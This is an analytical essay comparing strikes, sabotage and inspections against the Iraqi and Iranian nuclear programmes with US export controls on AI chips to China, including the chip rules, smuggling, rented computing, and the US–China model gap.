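In the mid-1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France and began installing it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Saboteurs, probably Israeli, damaged its core in a French warehouse in 1979, but France repaired it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, and Osirak's fuel, at 93% uranium-235, contained very little uranium-238. Iraq could have placed natural uranium around the core, but French technicians and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have had a good chance of noticing. France would then probably have cut off the fuel. The fuel was arguably the greater danger. France had delivered about 12 kg, roughly half of what the IAEA assumes a first bomb requires, and the strike did not destroy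 it.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". Iraq had explored its options before 1981 but had no firm plan. Saddam Hussein had imprisoned one of his best nuclear physicists, Jafar Dhia Jafar, after he defended an arrested colleague. After the strike, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge of the secret work.

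Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and by 1987 his scientists were working on the weapon itself. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 specialists and $400 million before the strike to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other insiders accused Hamza of exaggerating, and his dollar figures seem to be running totals rather than annual budgets. There is much stronger evidence that the programme grew than there is for how much it grew.

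Defenders of the strike say that it delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that Iraq's programme never fully resumed. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the programme's growth after 1981. But Braut-Hegghammer's own research gives the argument about delay some support. She found that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Its scientists turned mainly to separating uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Much of the design information was public, so Iraq could build a good deal of the equipment at home. Foreign suppliers had less control over this programme than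 France had had over Osirak.

Braut-Hegghammer calls the new programme grossly inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Whether the Israeli strike gained any time depends on what Iraq would otherwise have done with the reactor, which France had supplied and inspectors visited. If she is right that there was no weapons programme to stop, Israel destroyed a reactor and gave Saddam a reason to want a bomb. Any years the strike gained mattered only because he then invaded Kuwait, which brought an American-led coalition into Iraq before he could finish a bomb.

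### War and inspection in Iraq after 1991

American planners knew very little about the programme they set out to bomb in January 1991. According to the US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), the target list on the eve of the war contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The IAEA had also missed the programme, although it regularly inspected Tuwaitha. Its inspectors checked only the material and buildings Iraq had declared, while Jafar's teams worked elsewhere on the site.

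The ceasefire terms gave inspectors much greater powers. The UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and let inspectors destroy them, and kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq complied. Iraq hid equipment at first. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of the separation machines. That September inspectors found documents describing the bomb project. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

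The inspectors also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash effort to make one bomb from its French and Soviet reactor fuel. The bombing disrupted this effort. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all known weapons-usable uranium from Iraq and demolished the main buildings of the weapons project.

War and inspections together ended Iraq's nuclear programme, which the 1981 strike had not done. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led investigation, concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. This took a lost war, years of sanctions that impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and inspectors who could demand entry almost anywhere.

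It also failed to reassure the United States. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In their absence, American officials suspected that Iraq had resumed its weapons work. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. Iraq had disarmed, but it got little credit because nobody could confirm that it had stopped its weapons work.

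### Sabotage and assassination in Iran

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz, a site that opponents of the government exposed in 2002. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran halted work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly preserved key parts of that work. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

Around 2009 a computer worm now called Stuxnet began wrecking centrifuges at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 8,700 installed centrifuges. It based this estimate on records from the IAEA, whose inspectors were still visiting Natanz and could count the machines.

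Experts disagree about how much time Stuxnet gained. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, while other experts doubted this because enrichment had recovered. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout 2010, and by 2015 the country had about 19,000 centrifuges. Iran was already planning a much larger plant before the worm struck, so the expansion is weak evidence that the attack backfired. It is better evidence that losing 1,000 centrifuges did little lasting damage.

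According to Iran, assassins killed four scientists connected to its nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012. It blamed Israel. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attack and soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the leader of the old warhead project, was shot dead in November 2020. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and, unless other countries lifted sanctions, restrictions on inspections. Hardliners had already wanted such measures, and the killing helped them get the law passed.

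In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, in another attack that Iran blamed on Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. The timing suggests retaliation, although Iran was also bargaining with the United States over sanctions. Despite the sabotage, Iran produced this much more dangerous material within the week.

Killing scientists may have harmed Iran's nuclear programme in ways that centrifuge counts do not measure. Israel said that it killed at least 14 more scientists during the fighting of June 2025. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said in the interview, which was carried in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a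 year*. Designs survive in files, but only a small number of people have the experience of making them work. Outsiders can't easily measure the loss of that experience, and perhaps Iran can't either until it tries to build a weapon.

### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials wanted Iran to be at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

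The agreement limited Iran in ways that inspectors could measure:

| Item | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
| Highest enrichment | Almost 20%, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67% |
| Enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 300 kg of uranium gas, or 202.8 kg of uranium |
| Time to make material for one bomb | 2–3 months | About a year |

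Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. It also let inspectors into its centrifuge workshops and applied the Additional Protocol, a set of rules that lets the IAEA look for undeclared work. The IAEA developed these rules after its failure in Iraq. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the Protocol and monitoring the agreement at €10.4 million a year.

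Critics of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran objected that many of its limits would expire after 10 or 15 years and that sanctions relief would give Iran money for missiles and armed groups abroad. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

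Iran had 128 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in late 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Its total stock of enriched uranium was then 9,874.9 kg, almost 49 times the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The June 2025 figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

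Iran blames the American withdrawal for the dispute over inspections. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial that defends the later air strikes, replies that Iran "did not simply wait for diplomacy" and chose to build a stockpile far beyond any civilian need. Both points are true, because Washington abandoned the limits while they were working and nobody forced Iran to enrich uranium to 60%. Still, Iran probably would not have built this stockpile by 2025 had the agreement survived, because inspectors would have seen it happening and Iran would have lost its sanctions relief.

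### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked that morning, and the inspection never happened. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

President Trump said that the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme. Fortune (2025) reported that an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only a few months. Later American estimates were more favourable. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to Reuters' sources in the Ynet article. By these estimates, the strikes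 delayed a bomb by three to nine months.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that, according to Iranian officials, the damage had stopped enrichment. The stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived. Stopping production was still a real gain, because that stockpile had grown by an average of about 16 kg a month between late 2023 and June 2025. At that rate Iran would have added around 280 kg by November 2026, enough for six more bombs.

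Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attack, but afterwards they lost track of the uranium. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A new inspection agreement, signed in Cairo in September, lasted until November, when Iran ended it on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticising Iran. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Iran let inspectors visit almost every undamaged site at least once before the next war, but none of the bombed ones.

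### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva. They concentrated on Iran's leaders and conventional forces, although Israel also struck nuclear sites. After two months of war, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, partly because the most valuable remaining target, its enriched uranium, is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials have considered sending troops to seize it.

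A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June that gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that they reached no deal by the 17 August deadline. They had disagreed about inspections almost immediately. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran insisted on a final deal first, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* noted that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

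Inspectors have since visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA also does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported. An outsider could therefore no longer be confident of noticing if Iran moved towards a bomb, though none of this proves that it has.

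Iranian officials justify keeping inspectors out by arguing that the information inspectors gather could help the United States and Israel choose targets. This excuse is self-serving, but it points to a real problem. Twice in 18 months, military action followed critical IAEA findings. In November Washington offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. The Jewish Press holds that openness is the surest protection against attack, but a government that expects an attack anyway will think that disclosing its nuclear sites gives the attacker targets.

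### Delay, investment and visibility compared

Sabotage, air strikes and agreement all delayed Iran for a time, but they had very different effects on what outsiders could see.

| Intervention | Delay gained | Later investment | What outsiders could still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on Osirak, 1981 | Disputed; Iraq had to take a slower route | About a tenfold increase | Declared sites, but not the secret programme |
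| War and inspection in Iraq, from 1991 | Programme ended | No concerted effort to restart | A great deal until 1998, then little until late 2002 |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Estimates range from very little to two years | Centrifuges more than doubled by 2015 | As much as before |
| Iran agreement, 2016–19 | Material for a bomb about a year away, up from 2–3 months | Centrifuges cut by two-thirds | More than at any other time |
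| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | A bomb 9–12 months away, up from 3–6 months | Unknown | Most undamaged sites, no bombed ones |
| War with Iran, 2026 | No further delay in US estimates | Unknown | Bushehr only |

The estimates for the agreement and the 2025 strikes are not strictly comparable, since the first covers making the material and the second covers making the whole bomb. Even so, the agreement seems to have gained at least as much time as the strikes. It also left Iran with too little enriched uranium for a single weapon, while the strikes left it with enough for about ten. The bombing did, however, destroy plants that the agreement would have let Iran keep and later expand.

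The agreement was vulnerable to American politics. It fully constrained Iran for about three and a half years, and a single president could end American participation. A president can't cancel a strike that has already happened, but the strike has to be repeated if the target rebuilds, which is harder when the attacker doesn't know where the new sites are. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says his country built underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Iran had begun digging the plant at Fordow into a mountain years before anyone bombed it.

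### Attacks since 1941

The attacks on Iraq and Iran are among a fairly small number of attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks took place during wars already under way, including the Allied raids on Germany's heavy-water supply in Norway and Iraq's bombing of Bushehr in the 1980s.

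In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, to explain which states attack and when. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This makes it hard to judge whether attacks work, because if states attack the programmes they fear most, those programmes may have grown quickly even without an attack.

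Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude in *Attacking the Atom* that bombing has delayed some nuclear programmes, but not reliably. Success has depended on whether the attacker could find and destroy something the programme could not easily replace. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It warns that attacks on states with advanced nuclear capabilities may make the danger worse.

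Syria is the best example of a successful strike. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Syria seems to have relied heavily on North Korean help, and its government was fighting a civil war within four years. By contrast, Iraq in 1981 had oil money and trained scientists, and Iran in 2025 could already make its own centrifuges. The effects of a strike therefore seem most likely to last when the target depends on foreign help and lacks the means to start again.

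### Rulers who hold back their own programmes

Foreign attacks may matter less than the way a government treats its own scientists. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans tries to explain why nuclear projects have slowed even as the technology has become better known. He calculated elsewhere that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about 17.

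Hymans blames political meddling in states with weak institutions, where rulers tend to treat scientists as personal servants. These rulers demand quick results, promote loyal people over competent ones and punish anyone who reports bad news. Scientists respond by hiding problems, competing for favour and making promises they can't keep. Hymans counts Iraq as a leading example because Saddam spent heavily on a bomb and still did not have one after ten years.

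Tighter export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also made projects harder after 1970, so political meddling can't explain the whole slowdown. A larger share of the later projects were also in poor states with weak institutions, which makes the causes difficult to separate. But Jafar's case supports Hymans's argument. Before the Israeli strike, Saddam kept Jafar under arrest, though he was the man best qualified to lead a weapons programme. An attack can remove that kind of obstacle by convincing a ruler that his need for experts outweighs his distrust of them.

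### Where the comparison with AI holds

A country that loses AI equipment to sabotage or attack could rebuild it and hide the replacement, as Iraq did with its uranium work. It would still have the people who know how to train AI models, even after losing a data centre. It might also choose a route that foreigners were less able to block, as Iraq did after Osirak.

Nuclear programmes differ from AI development in what inspectors can count. The IAEA could account for Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to within a tenth of a kilogram, and had verified all but 8 kg of the total. Making this material takes large plants and months of work, and each kilogram can be in only one place. About 42 kg is enough for one bomb if enriched further, and the amount needed does not fall from year to year.

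Software has none of these properties. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy an AI model if a copy exists elsewhere. Advanced chips are easier to count, but they also do ordinary commercial work, and better training methods reduce the number needed for a given result. An inspector with an exact count of a country's chips would therefore still not know what it had built with them.

There is also no agreed point at which an AI system becomes equivalent to a bomb. The Iran agreement's negotiators could calculate a limit on centrifuges from the amount of uranium needed for one weapon, and a later government could check whether a strike had moved Iran further from having that amount. Without such a measure, a state that attacked a rival's AI project would struggle to know whether it had delayed the project by a month or a year.

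Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Because China has them, a strike on China would carry a risk of nuclear war that Israel did not face in 1981, even if the strike gained as much time as the 2025 bombing of Iran.

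## US controls on AI chips for China

The United States has so far relied mainly on denying China hardware for AI, rather than attacking its AI projects. Since October 2022 it has limited the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy and the machines that Chinese factories can use to make their own. These controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though nobody can say by how much. They have also strengthened Beijing's drive to build an independent chip industry, an effort that was well under way before 2022.

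### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which usually means it refuses them.

BIS mainly classifies chips by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

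The first rule, in October 2022, controlled chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the test of connection speed. It also covered smaller chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could combine many of them to do the work of a large one.

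Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so controlling only shipments from the United States would achieve little. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology or software, as nearly all do.

The limits on chipmaking equipment aim to stop Chinese factories from replacing the chips Nvidia can no longer sell there. They apply to factories that make "advanced-node" chips, which according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) include processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the densest working memory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the equipment limits and also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that feed data to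 an AI processor.

The most important machines come from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of those that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have no standing body like CoCom to settle their differences.

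### Four years of revisions

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment added |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan, including some model weights; never enforced |
| April–July 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20, then sales allowed again |
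| January 2026 | H200 sales to China considered case by case |
| June 2026 | One American developer ordered to seek licences for its best models |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 kept it below the limits, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the chip, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. The administration reversed this decision in July, and Nvidia later agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

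In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. Chips can now qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips exceed these limits. For chips within them, the seller must ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers, show that American buyers will not have to wait longer, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

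The US government has also tried to control AI models themselves. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a licence requirement for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The order affected allies as much as China. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

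The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally repeals the unenforced controls on model weights and restricts remote access to chips instead. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their own data centres abroad, as BIS (2026) had confirmed in May, but they could still rent time on chips owned by others.

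Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) from American chips, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The limit also applies to separate data centres that share their work, though there is an exception for commercial recommendation systems. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts using them for Chinese companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

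DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. A data centre at the new limit would need about five months for the same training run, so the rule would slow work on that scale but not prevent it, and would delay larger models more.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. In its announcement, BIS (2026) also says, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

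### Chips that China buys, rents, smuggles and makes

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI computing clusters, and China about 15%. The estimate counts clusters by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share.

Beijing as well as Washington now restricts Chinese purchases of US AI chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the government limits imports to make companies use Chinese processors. Several large internet companies had received only about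 10,000 each. Dividing the quarter's sales by the number of chips in Hong Kong gives $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200, so most of those chips were probably not part of that quarter's sales.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The best-known current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

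Chinese companies have probably also trained models on chips they could not legally import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, the chips may not have been smuggled, because the companies could have rented them abroad.

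Rented computing power may be the largest gap in the embargo. Singh cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, which estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the estimate is right, perfect enforcement of the November rule would cut China's current AI computing power by about a quarter. The actual loss should be smaller, since the rule allows exceptions and some customers will look for ways around it.

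China's own factories can't yet fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably grown since. Even so, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong are three times his figure. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several steps, which raises costs and spoils more chips. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory.

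### The gap between American and Chinese models

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Its measure combines results from many benchmarks. Chan's April estimate of several months or more is consistent with this.

A test by the British and American governments found a large gap in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

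| Task | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gained the ability to run any code, in 41 tests on browser software | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Completed the whole network attack, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would get less help with an attack. Kimi K3 still did better than earlier open models, scoring 32% on the browser benchmark as a whole, compared with 24% for the previous best.

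It is much harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Epoch's average begins in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. American companies also spend far more on AI and would probably be ahead without any embargo. But smuggling and rented chips have weakened the controls, so a strictly enforced embargo might produce a larger gap.

### The 18 products that escaped an earlier control

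An older American rule provides better evidence on cause and effect. In June 2007 BIS restricted sales to China of civilian products that could help the Chinese military. A draft had listed 77 products, but BIS cut the list to 59 after companies commented and officials reviewed each product's military uses, the size of American exports and whether China could buy it elsewhere.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the 18 dropped products to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Using data from 2000 to 2013, they compared Chinese companies that had imported controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only dropped ones. If patent applications had risen by 60% in the first group and 20% in the second, for example, the study would attribute the extra 40 percentage points to the rule, assuming applications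 would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. The study also adjusted for local conditions and for each company's earlier growth and research.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Controlled products imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled products imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
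| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Importers couldn't fully replace American goods with those from elsewhere, so they did more of their own research. The increase came mainly from private companies and began soon after the rule. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were simply copying foreign inventions. Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the controlled products rose by 361%.

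That last figure amounts to only 0.07 extra applications per supplier each year, or about one a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so a company that invented a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would appear to have been a supplier all along. This could exaggerate the effect.

BIS did not choose the 18 products at random, so their importers may have differed from other companies in ways that affected research. When Liu and colleagues matched each importer of controlled products with a similar company, the patent results held up, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically clear. They also found increases in a smaller sample, though several were uncertain. The study does not establish whether the new patents made companies more productive.

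Still, this is good evidence that an embargo can increase research in the target country without any order from its government. It is weaker evidence that China will soon make its own H200, because a leading AI chip is much harder to replace than most industrial products, and the United States now restricts both the chip and the equipment for making a substitute.

### What Beijing was already planning

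The Chinese government had been paying for a domestic chip industry for years before the US controls of October 2022. Its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in its third in 2024. Much of the latest increase might have happened without the controls. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the same percentage increase again would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan. On that crude estimate, the third round exceeded the earlier trend by only about 44 billion yuan.

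Two earlier rounds of the national fund are very little to base a trend on. American pressure also began before 2022, as the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, a few months before the second round. The fund is also only one source of money, alongside local subsidies, tax relief and state bank loans.

The controls probably changed demand for Chinese chips more than the state's plans. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia. Once Washington showed it could cut them off, they needed a second supplier, and Huawei gained customers whose orders helped pay for improvements. Allowing sales of the H20 and H200 did not undo this, because Beijing had decided that dependence on Nvidia was a danger in itself.

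Beijing's limits on H200 imports are also some evidence that China is not racing to AGI. A government that put getting there first above almost everything else would presumably let in all 600,000 chips. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI progress now to build a stronger chip industry later, so it may be racing to develop chips but not AI models.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to build models that use less computing power and to publish their weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after 2022 Chinese research shifted towards efficiency, including ways to compress models and run them cheaply. They also counted forks, the copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese projects related to language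 models each gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week, or about one every seven weeks. The increase for American projects was less than a tenth as large.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association. China was encouraging open collaboration in software by 2015, and its five-year plan for 2021–25 promoted open source. Chinese developers also had reason to want open models because the leading American companies did not offer their closed models in China. Publishing weights also helps developers win users abroad. The controls probably added to a trend that had several other causes.

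This is one of the more welcome effects for arms-race risk, because open models keep Chinese AI visible to outsiders. Washington could lose some of this visibility if it imposed further restrictions. Singh reports that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said developers there feared an American ban on Chinese open models.

### Minerals as retaliation

China has answered the chip controls by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and imposed stricter checks on graphite, after Washington had again tightened the chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite.

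China's better-known controls on rare earths had a different trigger. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links the first controls, in April 2025, to the tariffs that President Trump had just announced. Beijing expanded them that October. The controls helped persuade Washington to back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times, but it would be wrong to blame them on the chip controls alone.

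Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea in late October 2025, and China suspended the 2024 ban the following month. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China still requires general export licences for the minerals and forbids sales to the American military. Each country can therefore still restrict something that the other can't quickly replace.

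### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Dario Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that the controls reduce danger. He wrote that denying chips and equipment to autocracies could slow them for a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. He expected law and industry standards to restrain companies in democracies. His company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that does not make the argument wrong.

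Controls might help by letting the leader pause for longer before the follower catches up. If the leader stops improving its models while the follower carries on, the follower catches up after *L*/*s* months, where *L* is the lead in months and *s* is the follower's speed as a share of its normal speed. A seven-month lead therefore lasts seven months if the follower works at full speed, and fourteen if controls halve that speed. Nobody has measured *s*, and it could rise again as China replaces what the controls cut off.

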